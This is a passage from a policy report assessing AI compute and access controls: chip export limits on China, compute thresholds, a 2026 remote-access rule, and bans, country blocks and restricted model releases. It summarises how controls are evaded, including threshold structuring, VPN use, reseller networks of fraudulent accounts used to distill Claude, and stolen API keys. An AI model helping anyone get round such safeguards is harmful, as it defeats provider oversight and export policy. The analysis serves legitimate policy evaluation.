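The prices Chinese companies paid allow a rough estimate of how much compute the controls kept from them. According to Epoch AI, they spent almost $18 billion on H20s equivalent to 224,000 H100s. At the normal H100 price of about $25,000, the same money would have bought around 720,000 H100s, about 500,000 more than they got. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, so without the markup their buyers could have had another 226,000 to 452,000 H100-equivalents. Adding both gains to China's actual total gives 3.6 to 3.8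 million H100-equivalents, or 18 to 19% of the world's compute. By this estimate, the controls would have cut China's compute by 20 to 25%.

This calculation is rough because it holds spending fixed. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. On the other hand, they may have spent some of the H20 money on stockpiles ahead of an expected ban, and measuring H20s by their arithmetic speed understates their usefulness for inference.

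Other evidence is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Export controls would lower China's share, but so would the American boom in data center construction. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This might mean that they would not have bought many more chips even without the controls, or that they lacked the chips to earn more.

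Reports of shortages suggest that demand exceeded supply. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which draws on visits to leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. This is hard to reconcile with a second ChinaTalk estimate, which assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. Companies desperate for compute would be unlikely to leave four fifths of their chips idle. The estimate found that the work Chinese AI systems do needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, which at 20% use implies a total of 2.8 million, almost the same as the count of chips. The total falls to 1.9 million at 30% use and rises to 5.6 million at 10%, so the match between the two ChinaTalk figures depends heavily on a guess about how many chips are in use.

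### What a count of chips leaves out

China may be able to do less with its chips than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips achieve less in practice than their specifications imply. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, which makes a large cluster of them harder to keep running. These problems matter most for training. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built by 2025 and found that only two had used Chinese chips for training. China may therefore have plenty of compute to run models but too little to train better ones. In that case, the controls could have slowed the most advanced work by more than the 29% in the middle column suggests. Chips are only one route to a capable model, since developers can also use fraudulent accounts to copy some of an American model's abilities.

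China's total computing power may be irrelevant if the concern is military use. ChinaTalk guesses that surveillance, military-related and industrial systems account for 45,000 of the 237,000 H100-equivalents that China uses for inference, and calls this its least certain figure. A government that controls who gets chips can protect such a small share even when the total falls. C4ADS (2026), an organization that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Fifty-six chips are a negligible part of the national total, but these buyers are among those the controls were meant to stop.

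### Did the controls build up a rival industry?

Critics argue that the export controls created customers for Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to run on them. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Tan warns that limits on renting computing power could push Beijing further toward domestic chips.

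The controls also made China's compute harder to measure. Estimates of legal purchases fall in a fairly narrow range because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, but the top of the range for smuggled chips is seven times the bottom. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for China's AI computing systems as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque. The US government would have learned more about what Chinese developers could do from Nvidia's sales records than from the mix of routes through which China now gets compute.

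Supporters of the controls reply that the rival industry is still small. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. King thinks the limits on sales appear to be working, because China is on course to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. Huawei's growth also looks less impressive beside Nvidia's. Unlike suppliers in the drug and cybercrime markets, who only had to restore what they had lost, Huawei has to match a competitor that keeps improving. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

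Both sides can be right about the past, because the United States has restricted chipmaking machines and memory as well as finished chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Restricting those chips therefore gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have, while the controls on machines and memory limit how many of them it can serve. In the choice model, these latter controls lower the substitute's q and raise its c. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also identify memory as the bottleneck.

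The longer-term effect is more doubtful. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Loosening the controls may not bring Chinese customers back to Nvidia. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a far better chip than the H20. Nvidia had made about 250,000 for China by early March 2026, then stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Beijing granted approvals later that month, according to IFP, but in May Tan described its response to the H200 as lukewarm and reported that it was requiring Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips. Some of the shortfall in 2026 is therefore China's own choice, and although the move to domestic chips began as a way around the controls, it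 could continue after they end.

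## Reporting thresholds and identity checks at cloud providers

US export controls left Chinese companies free to rent restricted chips abroad, and by the end of 2025 renting was probably their largest source of computing power. To monitor rented compute, a government can set a threshold above which users or providers take on duties, and require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The threshold depends on the identity check, because a provider that doesn't know who its customers are can't tell one large user from several small ones.

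### The incentive to stay below a threshold

American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. A customer with $27,000 who wants to avoid a report might make three deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. Banks must add up the deposits a person makes on the same day and report suspicious patterns. They can do so only because they also record smaller deposits.

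Training-compute thresholds create a similar incentive. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds $500 million to a developer's profits after the cost of the compute, and crossing a legal threshold adds $5 million in compliance costs. A developer would then gain by stopping at the threshold only if it would otherwise have exceeded it by less than about 2%. Beyond that, it would lose more profit by training a smaller model than it saved on compliance. If compliance cost $50 million, the cutoff would rise to 26%.

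There is no public record of any developer keeping a model under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP for legal reasons. The incentive to do so is probably weak in both places. The European Commission can impose the heavier duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed.

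The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid reporting. These laws do not generally require developers below the threshold to publish their training compute, and outsiders could not distinguish a developer avoiding the rules from one that chose a smaller model to save money. An investigator with a bank's records can look for an unusual number of deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, but too few AI developers publish their training compute for anyone to run the same test on models.

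### What an identity check would record

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have recorded each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have identified the people who ultimately owned or controlled it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's work could train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

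Ownership is the most important item on that list for export controls. A provider that recorded only the name on the account would not know that a Singaporean customer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Tracing ownership would reveal the parent, but not a customer who rented through an unrelated firm. An identity check also doesn't reveal what a customer is computing. Billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, so a provider that combines them with a verified identity has most of what it needs to apply a threshold.

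The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports.

### How renting came under export control

Until November 2026, American export law required a license to ship an H100 to China, but not to rent a Chinese customer time on one in Malaysia. This was because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

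The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The bill had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a post from the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it as pending legislation.

The administration acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and was open for public comment until January. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

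| Measure | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Having a foreign customer; extra reports for large training runs | Not final when the administration changed in January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that provide remote access, under rules the Commerce Department would write | Foreign access to controlled technology | Passed by the House; not law in early December 2026 |
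| Rule of November 2026 | Companies that export, re-export or transfer advanced chips | Knowing that a data center will supply significant compute to companies from China and certain other countries, or sending chips to one of five added countries | In force |

The November rule still works by controlling the movement of chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Act could close that route because it would cover remote access.

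### What the November 2026 rule covers

The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. Morrison Foerster explains that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Shanghai startup INF Tech used in Indonesia would provide about seven times that much.

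Unlike the EU's and California's thresholds, this one limits how much computing power is available at once, regardless of how long a customer uses it. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore use a site below the threshold to run finished models or slowly train a modest one, but not to train a frontier model in a useful time.

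The rule also adds up compute across linked data centers. Data centers count as linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition is open to dispute, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the aggregation will work.

A data center's owner can also need a license after a sale, if it first serves local customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. This can apply even to an owner who took no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

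A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The US government considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that buyers with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which an identity check can't establish.

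If the rule covered only the five listed countries, it would encourage activity to move to a sixth. The part about Chinese customers should prevent this because it applies worldwide, but only when a supplier has the relevant knowledge. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask who will use the chips, even though the 2024 proposal for routine identity checks never took effect.

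Data centers that were already providing significant compute to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

### Could regulators detect work divided among providers?

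Adding up linked data centers does not reveal how much a customer rents from unrelated companies. Seferis and Fist (AAAI 2026) conclude that regulators could probably detect customers who split work across providers to stay below a threshold. They assume high coverage, with a few providers that all check identities and share their reports. Rahman (2026) finds that avoiding large clusters is feasible but costs several times more, with a penalty that grows with scale.

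If both findings hold, the developers that matter most for a compute threshold would find divided work a poor substitute. In the choice model from the section on economic theory, c would rise with the size of the project. A developer that values success enough, particularly a state, might still divide its work despite the higher c, so detection would matter most for such developers.

The conditions for detecting customers who split their computing across providers are not yet in place. The market includes many neoclouds, smaller companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out, and the November licensing rule does not require suppliers to pool customer records with competitors. Similarly, a bank can report three deposits of $9,000 from one customer, but if the customer spreads them across three banks, no bank sees anything unusual to report.

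Shared reporting also depends on honest providers. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, along with six related entities. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that officials cited a significant risk that the entities were involved in diverting advanced hardware to unauthorized users or uses. Megaspeed was a large, known company, and checking its customers' identities would not resolve concerns about the provider itself. Malaysia's government has told data centers not to host or serve any of the blacklisted entities, making it harder for them to continue operating by renting space elsewhere.

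### First effects of the remote-access rule

The rule disrupted chip supply within days. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

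Banks became more cautious too. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to pay for Nvidia-based computing infrastructure. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that efforts to spread the loan among more lenders have stalled and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Lenders want to know whether the chips can legally enter Indonesia and whether Washington might delay, refuse or withdraw a license.

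Early estimates of the business affected are hard to interpret. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the post by Nanos and colleagues, gives the firm's figure as $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. Because this figure combines delays and cancellations, it does not show how much business was permanently lost. Bloomberg identified four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it had reported no cancelled deals. A project that waits three months for a license and then goes ahead has only been delayed, and that delay counts as displacement if the project's customers are the ones the rule was meant to exclude.

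Cancelled plans can also exaggerate the effect. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies in Southeast Asia had contracted for "may not happen". He said operators reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, partly to lock in its price, and that half of that capacity is reserved for Chinese clients. Some of the lost capacity might therefore never have been built anyway.

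Lenders are extending the rule's reach beyond the countries it lists. The neocloud PaleBlueDot is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, and AsiaOne reports that lenders are asking whether the project needs a US license. They may also refuse to release money for chips until a borrower shows them one. A data center operator might find another customer or country, but it would still need financing. If lenders also pull back from projects that don't need a license, the result would resemble diffusion of benefits, although some of the lost projects would be harmless.

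Chinese banks could fill part of the gap. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan for ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centers in Southeast Asia. But Chinese loans do not help if Nvidia will not ship the chips. Western lenders also remain active in the region. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 up to 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, though nearly all of that period came before the rule.

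The rule could substantially reduce China's total compute. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that chips rented abroad provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and reports that about two thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. If Chinese companies lost all of these rented chips and replaced none, China's compute would fall by 23%. If they replaced half of the lost compute through smuggling, domestic chips or smaller rentals, it would fall by 11.5%. If they lost only the chips in Southeast Asia and replaced none, it would fall by about 15%. These are upper limits, because Washington may grant some licenses and the rule doesn't cover rentals below the threshold.

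Nobody knows precisely how many data centers serve Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Identity checks would reduce this uncertainty. Without them, researchers will struggle to tell whether Chinese customers have left or only become harder to identify.

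AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to shift training into China and run finished models abroad. The rule's design makes that plausible, because training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, which would quickly exceed the threshold, while developers can answer users' requests from many smaller sites. Inside China, they could train on domestic chips or on the restricted Nvidia chips already there, which Nanos and colleagues put at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

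A move into China would probably not replace all the lost training capacity. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity, because two leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75% below an H100 and their makers must compete with phone and car companies for manufacturing capacity. That fits the SemiAnalysis prediction if training moves to China but shrinks. The displacement rate for training would then be below 1, at least until Chinese manufacturers catch up. Training that did move would also be harder for the US government to see, because the government can't ask a data center in China about its customers.

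The rule's effect depends on who gets the chips that Southeast Asian operators want to sell. If American cloud companies buy them, the rule will have moved compute away from Chinese users. If dealers smuggle them into China, it will have replaced rented chips, which a provider can switch off, with chips that nobody can take back. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals for Chinese tenants and cancelled leases. The US–China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, so political negotiations could change the result before there is enough data to judge it.

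### The dispute over the value of thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend using thresholds as an initial filter, then testing the finished model to determine what precautions it needs. A filter can tolerate some errors, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some paperwork and the regulator spends some time on it.

The policy analyst Dean Ball takes the opposite view, that gains in efficiency make compute thresholds ineffective. His argument does not depend on displacement, because coverage shrinks even if no developer changes plans to avoid the law. Higher penalties or more careful identity checks would not prevent this. The legislature would have to lower the threshold, which would cover more harmless models, or use a different trigger. California already bases some duties on a developer's revenue, a trigger that efficiency gains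 do not weaken in the same way.

Efficiency gains do less damage to a reporting threshold if its purpose is to examine new capabilities when they first appear. The leading developers can combine better algorithms with more compute, so their newest models are still likely to cross the threshold. The threshold fails more clearly at supervising a capability already known to be dangerous, because models with that capability will eventually need less compute than the threshold.

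The case for a filter depends on displacement staying low. Suppose 20 developers would normally cross a threshold and two of them deliberately stay below it. The regulator still sees the other 18, but the two it misses may be the ones with the most to hide. Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky, so developers that avoid the threshold give up some capability. This argument is persuasive for a developer that would have to cut its compute by 90%, but weaker near the threshold, where efficiency gains also make avoidance easier. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the pace cited earlier, a developer that wants a capability requiring 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could reach it with 10^26 by waiting less than three months.

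There is little sign so far that developers avoid the EU's or California's threshold, so the loss of coverage that worries Ball is the better-supported problem for both. Avoidance is a bigger concern for the threshold on rented chips, because many of the companies it targets turned to foreign data centers after earlier controls stopped them from buying chips, and they have the money and motive to move again.

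## Account bans, country blocks and restricted access to models

Controls on chips do not stop people from using a model that runs on somebody else's chips. Companies that host models can close accounts, block countries or limit their most capable models to selected customers. The first data on whether such measures reduce use come from 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

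At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. But releases are rare, and broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly.

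A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people and found that the ban had no significant effect on total output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates that the ban initially cut Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%.

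None of these studies measured how many people stopped using ChatGPT, but Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found signs that people evaded the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 10% over the week.

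A search for a VPN doesn't prove that someone reached ChatGPT. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect. If total output stayed the same, most users may have evaded the ban, switched tools, or found that ChatGPT had added little to their work. Each explanation implies a different displacement rate, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

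### Scientists in blocked countries

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

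By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. The first major Chinese alternative, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the public until the end of that month. Over the whole period to March 2024, biomedical preprints from blocked countries were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use. The difference was 2.2 points in a second collection covering computing, physics, mathematics and related fields.

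Higher use in blocked countries does not prove that the blocks had no effect. Chinese scientists often have to publish in a foreign language, so they may have had more use for ChatGPT than scientists elsewhere. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked ones. Demand may also have varied within that group, but the differences would have to be large for the blocks to have substantially reduced use. If the block had halved use in China, about 45% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT without it, four times the rate in permitted countries.

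In the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, scientists' adoption did not differ significantly between blocked and permitted countries. Few scientists could have finished a paper with its help by then, so this comparison cannot show whether the block delayed adoption.

The classifier could also exaggerate the gap because it uses only the wording of abstracts, and scientists with legal access may have used ChatGPT for other tasks. Scientists don't represent everyone affected by a country block, since they have a strong motive to write good English and may be better than most people at finding workarounds. Bao and colleagues attribute the result to a market in accounts and intermediaries that developed soon after ChatGPT's launch.

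Many of these users seem to have kept using the service that had blocked them, and some people in China still use it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American data centers and tariffs. They could have used Chinese models without evading any block, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they didn't.

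### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of getting access anyway for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The developers got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

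None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's Commerce Ministry later answered a similar American accusation, that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

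Outsiders cannot check the account records behind Anthropic's claims. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on China. But other American developers have reported similar conduct. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that Google had documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

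When an operator replaces a banned account with a new one on the same service, its activity is displaced within that service. How much traffic the bans suppress depends on how long each account lasts and how quickly the operator replaces it. If an account works for 30 days before Anthropic bans it, and a replacement takes six hours to set up, the operator loses less than 1% of its traffic. If the ban comes after one day, the operator loses 20%. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours, but Anthropic has not published how long the accounts lasted.

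Even with that figure, the total would be unknown, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects on Claude. It cannot count undetected accounts, or tell how many questions the developers sent to other companies' models after losing access to Claude. It also cannot observe how much the developers would have used Claude without any bans.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to a news story from the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That is about nine times as many exchanges as Anthropic alleged in February, from a seventh as many accounts, so the number of banned accounts is a poor guide to volume. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek were sending their own customers' conversations to Claude and training on the answers.

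If the allegations are right, the bans and publicity in February did not end distillation. The larger figure doesn't prove that distillation grew, though, because it covers a different company and Anthropic may have become better at detection.

Just Security argues that account bans cannot end it, because developers have a great deal to gain and almost nothing to lose by trying. It recommends placing the developers on a US trade blacklist first, then imposing sanctions if they continue. Unlike a ban, a sanction applies to the company no matter which account or provider it uses. Companies can evade these measures too. According to research the article cites, some blacklisted Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

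Distillation may be partly a displacement effect of the chip controls. Anthropic contends that it lets Chinese developers close a gap the controls were meant to preserve, though large-scale distillation still takes advanced chips. Nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much their models gained from distillation.

### What banned actors did next

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The table lists cases in which someone may have carried on by another route, taken from that report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

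| Actor | What investigators documented | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| "A2Z", an influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024; Anthropic later exposed an operation on Claude linked to the same actor | Whether the actor moved because of the ban or had used both services all along |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | It returned to ChatGPT after its 2024 ban, and used other companies' tools to make videos | Which tools it used, and whether it would have turned to video anyway |
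| "Nine—emdash Line", an influence operation probably from China | Some of its accounts on X kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts | Whether another AI model wrote the later posts |
| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi; a matching campaign then appeared online | Which AI model, if any, took ChatGPT's place |
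| A Chinese-language phishing group | It asked ChatGPT how to automate its work with DeepSeek | Whether it did so |
| A criminal group planning mass break-ins | An AI model almost certainly helped write its attack code; Google does not think it was Gemini | Which model it was, and whether any provider had ever banned the group |

Only Stop News clearly came back after a ban. Finding A2Z on a second service is weaker evidence of displacement, because OpenAI says the actors it bans increasingly use several models at once. The criminal group's code shows that misuse happens where Google can't see it, but the group may never have used Gemini.

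Stop News also changed its methods. It had used many AI images before the ban, but afterward it used ChatGPT mostly for text, and the French government agency VIGINUM found that its AI-generated images had become much rarer. Few people saw what it published, and its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025. A researcher who looked only at whether the operation survived would record complete displacement, even though it may have done little harm before or after the ban.

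None of the actors in the table is known to have given up. An actor who gives up leaves nothing for an investigator to find, and one who moves entirely to a downloaded model also disappears from the providers' records. Dividing the known returns by the number of banned networks would therefore give only a lower limit for the displacement rate. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

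Some actors avoid bans by using other people's accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a customer's API key (a code that lets software use a model on the customer's account) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A know-your-customer check would have shown that the account belonged to a legitimate business.

A substitute that appears to be unmonitored may also depend on a monitored service. According to Google, Xanthorox, a tool sold on criminal marketplaces, was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial ones. The news site Security Affairs, summarizing Google's findings, reports that most malicious actors can't build their own models and depend on established services. Someone who leaves Gemini for a tool like Xanthorox may therefore still be using accounts that a large provider can close.

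### Open-weight models as the main substitute

Providers cannot cut off people who run downloaded models, because there is no account to close. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

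With open-weight models three months behind the best hosted ones, a banned user can still download a model roughly as capable as the best hosted model was in early September, so the ban denies them only the abilities that have appeared since then. Open-weight models have long been able to write a convincing scam email, so a scammer banned from ChatGPT loses little. A ban is a greater obstacle, at least for half a year, to a hacker who needs this autumn's best model to find a way into a well-defended network.

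Benchmarks may understate the practical difference between restricted models and their substitutes. The propagandists whom OpenAI found in June 2026 evaded a country block to use ChatGPT, even though strong Chinese models were free to download. Xanthorox's makers built on commercial models, even though the companies providing them could cut off access. Convenience or habit may explain some of this, but these actors behaved as though the substitutes were noticeably worse or harder to use.

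That evidence comes from companies that see only the people who use their services. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own systems, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If the claim is true, some well-resourced actors have already moved to running models themselves, and those who remain on hosted services are partly the ones for whom moving was hardest.

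When a few developers evade controls on a monitored model, they can also improve the unmonitored substitutes available to thousands of other users. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in December, is one of the three developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. If the distillation helped, Moonshot's fraudulent accounts shortened the lag for everyone who downloads Kimi, including people Anthropic has banned, but nobody has measured by how many weeks. Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

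### What restricted release can gain

A company can also withhold a dangerous capability from the public before anyone misuses it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

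Restricting a model gives defenders time before others match it, and the value of that time depends on how fast the defenders work. Suppose a new model makes a large set of flaws exploitable, and defenders with early access fix 10% of the remaining ones each month. If the first comparable open-weight model arrives after six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the lag in cybersecurity, they will have fixed about half. If it arrives after three months, they will have fixed 27%. If they fix only 2% a month, 88% of the flaws will still be open even after the longer lag.

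The time gained by restricting access to a model is shorter if a competitor releases an equally capable hosted model without similar limits. It may be longer if the restriction also slows distillation, which requires a large volume of the model's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillers have far fewer ways to reach a model that only selected organizations can use.

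Anthropic no longer reserves this level of capability for selected organizations. Since June 2026 it has sold Claude Fable, a version with strong cybersecurity safeguards, to the general public. Organizations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This resembles restricting access by task, since anyone can use the model but only approved users can get its full help with hacking.

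The first misuse figures are consistent with some benefit. Anthropic's September 2026 report found only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which was distillation. All the other cases involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Misuse therefore continued, but with less capable models, which may have reduced the harm per act. The evidence is limited because Fable was on general sale for less than three months of the period and Anthropic can report only the misuse it found. Restricted access also relies on every approved organization protecting its account, which can fail, as the stolen API key shows.

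### Should providers keep suspicious users where they can see them?

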